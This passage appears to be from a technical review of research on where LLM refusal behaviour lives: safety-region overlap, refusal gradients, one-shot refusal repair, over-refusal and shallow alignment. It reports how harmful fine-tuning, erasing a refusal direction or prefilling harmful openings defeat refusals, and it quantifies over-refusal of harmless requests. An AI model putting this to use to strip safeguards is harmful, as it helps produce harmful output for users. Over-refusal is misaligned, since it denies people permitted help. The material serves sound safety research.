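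Four of the five methods give every component a score and keep the highest-scoring ones. SNIP and Wanda select individual weights. SafeNeuron selects neurons (here, rows or columns of a weight matrix) that rank highly for every harmful request in the dataset. NLSR works on LoRA matrices, small add-on matrices that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The fifth method, SafeLayer, looks for consecutive layers.

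For each method, the first dataset came from the paper that introduced the method. The other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions. All ten covered many kinds of harm. The models for the first four methods came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of parameters that appear in all the regions, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

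IoU = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R₁₀| / |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀|

Identical regions have an IoU of 1, and regions with no parameter common to all of them have an IoU of 0. Li, Su and colleagues also found a utility region for each method, using ordinary requests, and measured the overlap again after removing it from every safety region. The ranges below cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs:

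| Method | Requests per dataset | IoU of ten regions | IoU without utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Only the activations in Wanda's score vary between datasets, and they come from refusals with much the same wording. Its rankings would therefore be similar whether or not the chosen weights matter for refusal, so its higher overlap does not make it the better method.

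The 0.01 for NLSR, on a Mistral model, is also hard to interpret. NLSR trains new LoRA matrices for each dataset, and only the product of the two matrices affects the model. Two training runs could therefore change the model's behaviour in nearly the same way even if the large entries in their matrices are in quite different places.

### Why the layer method failed

The first of SafeLayer's two steps compares how similar a model's activations are for two harmless requests with how similar they are for a harmless and a harmful one. The two similarities differ little in early layers. A gap opens in the middle layers and then levels off. Li, Su and colleagues found this pattern with all ten datasets, but the second step did not work on all of them.

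The second step is supposed to find exactly which layers control refusal. It scales the weights in a range of layers up or down and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model then refuses. The range should end where this count is highest, or lowest if the weights are scaled down. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so the team used keywords and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. They could not reproduce the published counts, and different datasets gave different end layers. In Llama-3-8B, the count peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28.

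The models therefore seem to start distinguishing harmful from harmless requests at a consistent depth, but this does not show which layers turn that distinction into a refusal.

### How much can ten regions share?

For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the top 1% of weights, the IoU across ten regions is 0.29. This reflects more overlap than it may seem to, because IoU across ten regions is a strict measure. A weight that appears in nine of the ten counts as a failure to overlap, just like a weight that appears in only one.

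SNIP regions all have the same size, which makes it possible to calculate how much they could share. Suppose each region has s weights and a fraction f of them is common to all ten. Each region then has (1 − f)s other weights, which makes 10(1 − f)s across the ten regions, counting repeats. If no two regions share any of these, they add 10(1 − f)s weights to the union. If each appears in nine regions, the most possible without being common to all, they add only a ninth of that. The IoU must therefore lie between two values:

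f / (f + 10(1 − f)) ≤ IoU ≤ f / (f + (10/9)(1 − f))

Solving for f gives

10 × IoU / (9 + IoU) ≤ f ≤ 10 × IoU / (1 + 9 × IoU)

For an IoU of 0.29, f is between 0.31 and 0.80. Somewhere between 31% and 80% of each region is common to all ten.

Regions of 1,000 weights show what the extremes look like. At the upper end, all ten regions share 803 weights and each has 197 of its own. The union has 803 + 1,970 = 2,773 weights, and 803 / 2,773 is 0.29. At the lower end, the ten share only 312 weights, but every other weight is missing from just one region, so any two regions have about 92% of their weights in common. Between these extremes, the average overlap of two regions can be smaller, but it cannot fall below about two thirds. (It is lowest when about 54% of each region is common to all ten and the other weights appear in three or four regions each.)

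This overlap is far larger than chance would give. If each region were a random 1% of the weights, a given weight would be in all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and in at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The expected IoU would therefore be about 10⁻¹⁹, and a model with seven billion weights would almost certainly have none that were in all ten regions.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, because large weights can dominate a SNIP ranking on almost any text. The utility regions are a better comparison.

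### What remains after removing the utility region

Li, Su and colleagues removed the top 2% of weights for ordinary tasks from the ten SNIP regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the overlap between the regions (IoU) fell from 0.29 to 0.18. They take this as a sign that safety and usefulness are entangled.

The size of the fall shows how entangled the shared weights are. Take the union of the ten regions as 1, so that the core common to all ten is 0.29, and let a be the part of the core that the removal takes away. The removal also takes at least a from the union, so

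(0.29 − a) / (1 − a) ≤ 0.18

which means that a is at least 0.134, or 46% of the core. Nearly half of the weights common to all ten regions, or more, are therefore also among the top 2% for ordinary tasks. Chance would give 2%. The same calculation for SafeNeuron shows that at least 82% to 88% of the shared neurons, depending on the model, are also in the utility region. That is less surprising, because a neuron that ranks highly for every harmful request may well do so for any request.

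Some of the SNIP core remains. If the reduced regions are still about equal in size, an IoU of 0.18 means that 20% to 69% of each region is shared by all ten.

The function of this remaining core is less clear. Since the refusals used for scoring are similar, weights that help the model write phrases such as "I'm sorry" could rank highly in every dataset. The overlap therefore does not show that a model uses the same weights to recognize different kinds of harm.

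### The source and topic of the requests

The ten datasets also varied little. To compare them, Li, Su and colleagues computed an embedding of each request (a vector that represents its meaning) and averaged the embeddings within each dataset. The averages for the nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF were almost identical, while the average for the dataset from the original paper differed slightly.

That difference had a clear effect on SafeNeuron regions in Llama-3-8B. The IoU of several regions can only stay the same or fall as more regions are added. With the utility region removed, adding the last of the nine similar samples lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, as if the regions were converging on a stable set of parameters. Adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The team saw similar patterns with the other methods. The two sources may differ in style and length as well as topic, so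 the result doesn't explain why the source matters.

To test the effect of topic, the team built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. They used five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. Overlaps between pairs of regions varied more than for the mixed datasets. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar requests also had more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

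Five categories give only ten pairs, and each category appears in four of them, so the evidence is weak. For SNIP on the smaller Llama-2 model, the correlations were not statistically significant even if we treat the pairs as independent. A correlation would also appear if some of the weights simply process words about drugs or computers. Harmless requests on the same topics would be a useful control.

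### Four explanations for the low overlap

Different sets of requests may pick out different weights because the scores are noisy. A score computed from 128 requests is an estimate, and small errors can move many weights across the cutoff. If noise is the main cause, overlap should rise steadily as more requests are used, and two samples from the same source should differ almost as much as two samples from different sources.

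Research on circuits, the components and connections that carry out a task, gives reason to take noise seriously. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability caused by resampling the data from instability caused by choices in the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits found from different samples of 1,000 examples. Modifying a common gradient-based method made the circuits more stable, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the original circuits did, so some of the original instability came from the method. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, circuits became steadily more consistent as the datasets grew.

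Li, Su and colleagues kept the number of requests fixed for each method, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement more data would remove. Noise probably does not explain all of the disagreement, because changing the source of the requests mattered much more than drawing another sample from the same source.

**Weights shared with ordinary abilities.** If the shared core consists of weights that ordinary abilities also use, removing utility weights should shrink it, as it did, and damaging it should harm those abilities along with refusal. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found safety neurons that were consistent across trials and overlapped heavily with neurons for helpfulness. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in weight space that affect only safety, but the directions with strong effects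 increased both usefulness and harmfulness.

Because safety shares weights with other functions, the regions overlap very little once researchers keep only the weights that serve safety alone. This sharing doesn't explain why the regions differ in the first place, since every dataset could pick out the same shared weights.

If refusals of different harms depend on different weights, damaging the weights found with drug requests should weaken refusals of drug requests more than refusals of hate speech, and larger datasets should not remove the difference. Activations show a similar pattern. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare refusals across their 11 sets of prompts and found a small core of features common to the sets, plus many that appeared in only one or a few. They did not test whether weights follow the same pattern.

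**No intrinsic region.** Importance could also decline gradually across the model, making any cutoff arbitrary, or other parts could take over when one is damaged. Li, Su and colleagues mention both possibilities. In either case, overlap would stay low even with very large datasets. More tellingly, damaging the weights common to all ten regions would weaken refusal no more than damaging the same number of high-scoring weights from a single region.

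These explanations can all be partly true. The figures are consistent with a shared core of weights, many of which also serve ordinary tasks, plus others whose selection depends on the dataset.

### Testing what the regions do

Two regions with few weights in common can still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five small Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a text, searching for circuits separately with words grouped by how common they are. The circuits looked different across groups, but repeated searches with the same group also gave different circuits. Connections found only with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

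They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, because otherwise a finding of "no difference" could mean only that the test was too weak. They trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. Using the same procedure, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

Qi and colleagues found some evidence of this kind for refusal. The weights they selected with one set of requests also mattered for refusal on two other sets.

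The most direct test across kinds of harm studied how models write harmful answers rather than how they refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used SNIP scores to find weights that help a model write harmful answers once it has failed to refuse. They found these weights using requests about one kind of harm, leaving out any that also belonged to the kind they would test. Removing the weights greatly reduced harmful answers about almost every other kind. Weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped more with each other than with weights for trivia questions. However, the weights for writing harmful answers were largely separate from those for refusing (IoU below 0.033), so refusal may be organized differently.

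Orgad and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.02% between two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B that both weaken refusal when removed. One set is about 2,600 times larger than the other. If the figure is an IoU, its maximum is about 0.04%, which it would reach if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger.

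For refusal, the corresponding experiment would be to damage the weights common to all ten regions and, separately, an equal number of weights found with only one dataset, then measure refusals for each kind of harm, along with ordinary abilities. Li, Su and colleagues did not run this experiment and left the link between overlap and actual safety to future work.

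## Why do refusal gradients share so few directions?

Several studies report that refusal gradients lie mostly along a few directions, even though the safety regions in the previous section changed with the dataset. Both findings can be true because a single direction can involve millions of weights, and the top 1% of weights can still differ between two nearly parallel gradients.

Papers often conflate two meanings of "few directions". The first is that the gradient for one weight matrix on one example may have low rank, meaning it is the sum of a few simple matrices. Any short text produces such a gradient, whatever its subject. The second is that the gradients for many different examples may resemble one another. Only this resemblance could explain why training on some refusals changes how a model responds to other requests.

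### Singular values, cumulative energy and stable rank

To count directions, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ and v₁ are vectors of length 1, and u₁v₁ᵀ is their outer product, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u₁ times the j-th number of v₁. The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are at right angles to each other, as are v₁, v₂ and so on. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of the pieces, in descending order. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix.

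Rank counts a tiny piece the same as a huge one, so two other measures are more useful for gradients. The cumulative energy of the top k directions is their share of the sum of squared singular values:

energy(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The stable rank divides the same sum by its largest term:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 12. The top direction therefore holds 9/12, or 75%, of the energy, and the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.33. If all four singular values were equal, the top direction would hold 25% of the energy and the stable rank would be 4.

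To compare examples, researchers write each example's gradient as a row of a matrix. The matrix's stable rank is 1 if all the rows are multiples of the same vector, and equals the number of examples if the rows are equally long and at right angles to each other.

### Why a short text has a low-rank gradient

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, computed the gradient of the loss on a refusal for the attention and MLP matrices of four chat models. Most of the singular values were close to zero. The energy in the top directions was:

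| Directions | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An attention matrix in these models can have thousands of nonzero singular values, so 92% of the energy in 20 directions seems remarkable. But much of this concentration follows from how gradients work. Suppose a weight matrix A turns the input xₜ at token t into the output yₜ = Axₜ, and let δₜ be the slope of the loss with respect to yₜ. The gradient for A is then a sum of one outer product per token:

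∂L/∂A = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

Each outer product has rank 1, so the sum has rank at most T, the number of tokens. In one of the study's examples, a question about bypassing security checks and the two-sentence refusal that follows come to perhaps 40 tokens, including the markers that separate the turns. The gradient for this example therefore has at most about 40 nonzero singular values. The same limit would apply to any other text of that length, such as a cake recipe.

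The limit alone doesn't explain the 0.92. If 40 tokens contributed equally large pieces at right angles to each other, 20 directions would hold only half the energy. But the inputs at different tokens are usually far from perpendicular. If the few very large activations that motivated Wanda are the same ones at most positions, they make the inputs similar in any text.

The reported energies are also too low for a single short example. With 40 tokens, the top 100 directions should hold all of the energy, but the table gives 0.95 to 0.98, and for Llama-2 even 1,000 directions hold only 0.99. The calculation seems to have covered much more text, perhaps a batch of refusals. In that case, the 0.92 partly reflects similarity between examples and mixes the two meanings of "few directions".

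Zhang and colleagues describe the concentration of safety gradients as the highest, but they compare it only across models. They used their other tasks (writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems and summarizing dialogues) to fine-tune the models, and they report no gradient spectra for these tasks. The figures therefore do not control for the length or style of the text. Gradients from ordinary questions and answers with the same number of tokens would provide the missing baseline.

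The study measures similarity between examples more directly by scoring, from 0 to 1, how far the directions in one refusal's gradient overlap with those in the average gradient over a set of refusals. Three refusals of general requests scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across the four models. However, a high score can arise by chance, because the overlap expected by chance is the larger of the two gradients' numbers of directions divided by the number available. An average over hundreds of texts can have thousands of directions, and if the comparison included all of them, almost any gradient would score close to 1. The appendix prints all three refusals with "I" as the first word, though the main text has one starting with "Sorry", and shared openings affect the overlap.

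### Restoring refusal with one example

The most striking result in *Safety at One Shot* is behavioural. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which largely removed their refusals. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single refusal. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
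|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked almost equally well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also barely affected what the models had learned from ordinary data. When the harmful examples were mixed with training data for database queries, the repair lowered the Llama model's score on that task from 97.3 to 97.1.

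The team attributes this to the low rank of the safety gradient. But any single example has a low-rank gradient, whatever its content, so low rank within one example can't be the reason. For one refusal to restore many others, their gradients must point in similar directions, so that a step that makes one refusal more likely also makes the others more likely. In the toy model from earlier sections, the activation h₁ is 2 for every harmful request, so every refusal produces the same gradient and a thousand examples provide no more information than one.

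Real refusals are less interchangeable. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Training on one refusal of a general request lowered the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but training on one about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and training on one about personal financial advice lowered it only to 15.2%. Refusals of different requests seem to share much of their gradient, but not all of it.

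In another test, the team changed the weights using only the leading directions of a refusal's gradient. According to the main text, 20 directions were enough to restore refusal, while an appendix describes a near-complete recovery at 50. This is better evidence than the spectrum because it shows that these directions change the model's behaviour. Moderately larger changes to the weights made the model refuse ordinary requests as well.

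Repairing the models with one refusal may therefore have made them refuse too much. The repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals, 16.4% instead of 23.6% for Mistral. The tests of usefulness would miss most over-refusal because they covered general knowledge, mathematics, writing and similar tasks, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also found that recovery took at most ten passes in Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They proved that recovery speed need not depend on model size, but the proof assumes that the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. The gradient spectra do not establish this assumption because they do not measure curvature.

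### Why identical openings produce similar gradients

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the similarity between refusals to their opening words. The argument starts at the end of the model, where the final matrix turns the last activation h into a score for every token. Let wₖ be the column of that matrix, W, that belongs to token k. The score is oₖ = wₖ · h (ignoring a constant), and the probabilities p come from the scores through a softmax. If the target refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is

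L = −log pᵣ = −oᵣ + log(e^o₁ + e^o₂ + …)

The slope of this loss with respect to oₖ is pₖ for every token except r, where it is pᵣ − 1. As a vector, this is p − e, where e has a 1 at position r and zeros elsewhere. Since h affects each score through wₖ, the gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = W(p − e) = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − wᵣ

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the target token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. When every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example contributes the same target vector, wᵣ.

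Suppose there are only three possible openings, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with token vectors of equal length at right angles. On one request the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and on another 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If the target is "I" both times, p − e is (−0.8, 0.1, 0.7) for the first request and (−0.7, 0.1, 0.6) for the second. Their cosine similarity is more than 0.99, although the requests may have nothing else in common. If the target for the first request is changed to "Sorry", p − e becomes (0.2, −0.9, 0.7), and its cosine similarity to (−0.8, 0.1, 0.7) is only 0.19.

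The targets alone have a simple stable rank. Stack the vectors e for N examples into a matrix E. Each column belongs to one token, and no row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are at right angles. The squared singular values are then just the numbers of times each opening occurs. They add up to N, which gives

stable rank of E = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (its share)

If all refusals share one opening, the stable rank is 1. With three openings that have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, it is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and with four equally common openings it is 4. Rare openings barely raise the stable rank. If 90% of refusals begin with "I" and ten other openings have 1% each, it is only 1.11, even though there are eleven openings.

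The gradient also depends on the model's predictions, which can hide variety in the targets. If a model is certain to begin with "I" and is trained on m other openings in equal shares, every gradient includes the same push away from "I". The stable rank of the p − e vectors is then 2m/(m + 1), which is below 2 for any m. For 16 openings it is 1.88, although the targets alone have a stable rank of 16.

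### Testing the account in OLMo-2

Labunets tested this account on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model with one billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of the model from several stages of its training. Erasing the refusal direction clearly affected refusals in versions from supervised fine-tuning onwards. The base model rarely refused, and the same method found no working refusal direction in it.

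A training step changes weights, which then change activations, so the formula for h doesn't directly give the step's effect on activations. Labunets measured that effect by taking one tiny step on the first token of an answer, recording how the activations moved and then restoring the weights. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards compliant answers, or towards random English words, moved them the opposite way. This may be because, according to the formula, any target other than the expected "I" includes a push away from "I". The refusal direction may therefore partly separate the usual opening of a refusal from everything else.

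The match was partial. At layer 7, where erasing the refusal direction works well, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven datasets, ignoring sign. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The movements and the model's actual refusal activations also had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3 for 60 prompts. The remaining directions matched less well, and at layer 7 their overlap depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

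The next experiment kept the model fixed and varied the targets. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with "I" and paired them with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients, but at the last layer the increase soon levelled off, as calculated for a model that always predicts "I". From the last layer back to layer 7, the stable rank grew by a factor of 1.93 to 2.47, so the gradients still reflect the variety in the openings after passing back through the model.

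In the most relevant test, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, depending on the copy, with each opening used about equally often. By the formula above, the stable ranks of the targets are 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (With 40 examples and 16 openings, at least one opening must occur three times, and 40/3 is 13.3.) To compare the copies fairly, the main measurements used the earliest version of each that refused at least 60% of the questions.

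Copies trained on more varied openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank, and erasing a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. The largest fall in the refusal rate over the whole of training was 0.55 with 8 openings (22 of 40 questions) and 0.375 with 16 (15 of 40). This advantage would be worthwhile if it held up, but a difference of seven answers from one small model is weak evidence.

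The test also covers only one kind of damage. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, erasing several might remove refusal as well as erasing one did before. Labunets did not test this and considers varied refusals alone unlikely to be a complete defence. The calculations cover only the first token of an answer and only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other losses.

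### How much is due to the answers and how much to the requests?

If similar answers were the whole explanation, refusals of harmless requests would have equally concentrated gradients. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They paired 200 harmless prompts with helpful answers, then with the refusals that belonged to 200 harmful prompts. For each group, they stacked the gradients of the individual examples and computed the energy in the top ten directions:

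| Prompts | Answers | Energy in ten directions | After subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Helpful | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Harmless | Refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmful | The same refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the 200 gradients had been equally long and at right angles to each other, the ten directions would have held 5% of the energy. Replacing helpful answers to harmless prompts with refusals raised their share from 29% to 57%, so refusals produce similar gradients even when they make no sense as answers. This increase is more than half of the gap between helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. But most of the increase comes from the average gradient. After the average is subtracted, the answers account for 8 percentage points of the remaining 35-point gap, and the prompts for 27.

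The outer products from earlier show how both can matter. For a single token in each of two texts, the similarity of the gradients is a product:

similarity of δ₁x₁ᵀ and δ₂x₂ᵀ = (similarity of δ₁ and δ₂) × (similarity of x₁ and x₂)

Similar answers tend to make the output slopes δ alike, and similar prompts make the inputs x alike. If the slopes have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the inputs have a similarity of 0.5, the gradients have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Harmful prompts share activations that harmless ones lack, including those along the refusal direction, so their gradients should be more alike than those of harmless prompts, even when the answers are the same.

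Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts and refusals interact to produce the extra concentration. The wording of the prompts, rather than their harmfulness, could instead explain this, because harmful prompts in standard test sets are often phrased alike, while ordinary requests vary widely. A refusal may also behave differently when randomly paired with a prompt it wasn't written for. Testing harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in style and topic would help settle this, as would testing the missing combination of harmful prompts and compliant answers.

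### How shared gradients can cause over-refusal

Similar gradients have a side effect, because a training step on one request also changes the response to others. For a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous, Chen and colleagues define a margin between a refusal and a helpful answer:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let g(refuse) and g(help) be the gradients of the losses on these two answers, and let ḡ be the average gradient from refusing harmful requests. A training step of size η along −ḡ changes the margin by

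Δm ≈ η × [g(refuse) · ḡ − g(help) · ḡ]

The step therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless request whenever ḡ is more closely aligned with refusing it than with answering it, even if every training label is correct.

In the toy model's original training step, the gradient for refusing a harmful request is (−0.538, −0.269). For a harmless request, the gradient is (0, −0.731) for refusing and (0, 0.269) for helping. Their dot products with the first gradient are 0.197 and −0.072, so training the model to refuse the harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one. A step with η = 0.1 raises the harmless request's margin by 0.1 × 0.269, or 0.027, entirely through w₂. This raises the probability of refusing that request from 0.269 to 0.274.

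To test whether real models behave this way, Chen and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding ones, none of which had been used in training. In three models, the ten shared directions contained 82% to 89% of the energy of the average harmful gradient. For 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts, the pull towards refusal within those directions was larger than any effect outside them. The predicted and actual changes in the margin had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37. Together, these results show that the gradients predict the direction of the pull for most prompts but explain only part of how much the margin changes.

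Helpful examples can outweigh this pull from the harmful ones during training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful, harmless and dangerous-sounding prompts, all with suitable answers, lowered the average margin in Llama-2-7B from 0.215 to −0.093. Shared gradients can slow this correction, but enough well-chosen harmless examples can still improve the model.

The activations may be another part of the problem. In Llama-2-7B, a simple classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous best at layer 13, with a score of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By layer 29 the score had fallen to 0.678, so a distinction present in the earlier layer had become less clear.

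### Removing the shared directions

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called GOAL, which finds the ten main directions in the gradients for refusing harmful requests. During training, it removes the part along those directions from the gradient of each harmless example that sounds dangerous, and leaves all other gradients alone. A second component pushes apart the final activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

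Removing part of a helpful gradient can reduce refusals if that part would have raised the probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful answer. Otherwise, the removal might take away what opposed refusals. Chen and colleagues found that the removed part favored the refusal in this way in 70% to 76% of the cases they checked. This can happen because both answers respond to the same prompt in similar language.

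In the toy model, an ordinary step towards helping with the harmless request lowers w₂, which also weakens refusal of harmful requests. Removing the part of the harmless gradient that lies along the harmful gradient leaves (−0.108, 0.215). A step against this remaining gradient with step size 0.1 raises w₁ by 0.011 and lowers w₂ by 0.022. These changes cancel on a harmful request, because w₁ counts twice there. On a harmless request, 80% of the original correction remains.

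The main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat come from training on 500 examples. The first two columns of figures give the share of dangerous-sounding harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last gives the share of safe responses to harmful ones:

| Training | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.5% | 80.0% | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 89.8% | 96% |
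| Half weight on harmful examples | 68.6% | 89.8% | 86% |
| Shared directions removed | 72.0% | 92.0% | 95% |
| Full GOAL method | 77.0% | 95.1% | 96% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning on suitable examples. Removing the shared directions added a further six percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard with little loss of safety, whereas giving harmful examples less weight instead made the model noticeably less safe. Human raters judged 76.0% of the full method's responses to 200 such prompts to be helpful and correct, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, which already answered most of these prompts, the gain on OR-Bench-Hard over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.2 points.

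To check that the choice of directions matters, Chen and colleagues also removed ten random directions, and separately the ten main directions for ordinary harmless examples. The share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered fell from 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.7% and 51.2%, respectively. The fall for random directions is hard to explain. Training adjusted more than a million weights, so ten random directions should contain less than 0.001% of a gradient's energy, and removing them should change almost nothing. Yet the share fell by six points, when repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Some other difference between the runs may have contributed, and it could also affect the comparison with the harmful directions.

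## Why does safety training change mainly the first words of an answer?

Safety training changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer far more than for the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models. They call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it makes refusal fragile, because little else stops a harmful answer once it has started without a refusal.

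### Differences between chat and base models

At each token position, the team compared the two models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = P(v₁) log[P(v₁)/Q(v₁)] + P(v₂) log[P(v₂)/Q(v₂)] + …

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the base model's. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability. Suppose the only options are to refuse or to comply. If the chat model refuses with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.3, the divergence is 0.96. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.04.

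The team computed the divergence along harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. In both families, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are close to the base model's.

In ordinary use, changing the first few tokens is usually enough to make an answer safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Starting the base models' answers with refusal openings like these reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal, so training can make it behave safely just by making the opening more likely.

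Harmful openings make harmful answers more likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers in ordinary use, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when its answer already began with five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. It still avoided harm in 43% of cases with 40 tokens, so its safe behaviour does not depend entirely on the first words.

### The gradient of expected harm

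Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives an explanation from how much each token position contributes to the gradient. The explanation applies to training that lowers the expected harm of a model's own answers, as RLHF does.

1. Give every complete answer y a harm score between 0 and 1. Let hₜ be the expected harm after the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Before the first token it is h₀, and after the last token it equals the actual harm.

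2. Let Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ be the change that token t brings. The changes add up to the difference between the actual and the expected harm:

   Harm(y) = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

   Given the text so far, Δₜ is zero on average, because hₜ₋₁ is already the average of hₜ over the possible next tokens.

3. Let sₜ be the slope of log P(yₜ | earlier tokens) with respect to a parameter θ. This is the score function, which measures how a small change in θ affects the log-probability of the token the model picked. It also averages zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities must always sum to 1.

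4. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradient of expected harm is therefore

   ∂E[Harm]/∂θ = E[Harm(y) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)]

5. Replacing Harm(y) with the sum from step 2 gives a product Δᵢsⱼ for every pair of positions. If i comes before j, Δᵢ is already fixed when the model picks token j, and sⱼ averages zero. If i comes after j, Δᵢ averages zero whatever token j was. Only the products with i = j remain. (The constant h₀ drops out because every sⱼ averages zero.)

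6. The average of Δₜsₜ is the covariance of hₜ and sₜ, a measure of how far the two vary together across the possible next tokens:

   ∂E[Harm]/∂θ = E[Cov(h₁, s₁)] + E[Cov(h₂, s₂)] + … + E[Cov(h_T, s_T)]

A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. If the first k tokens always determine how harmful an answer will be, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

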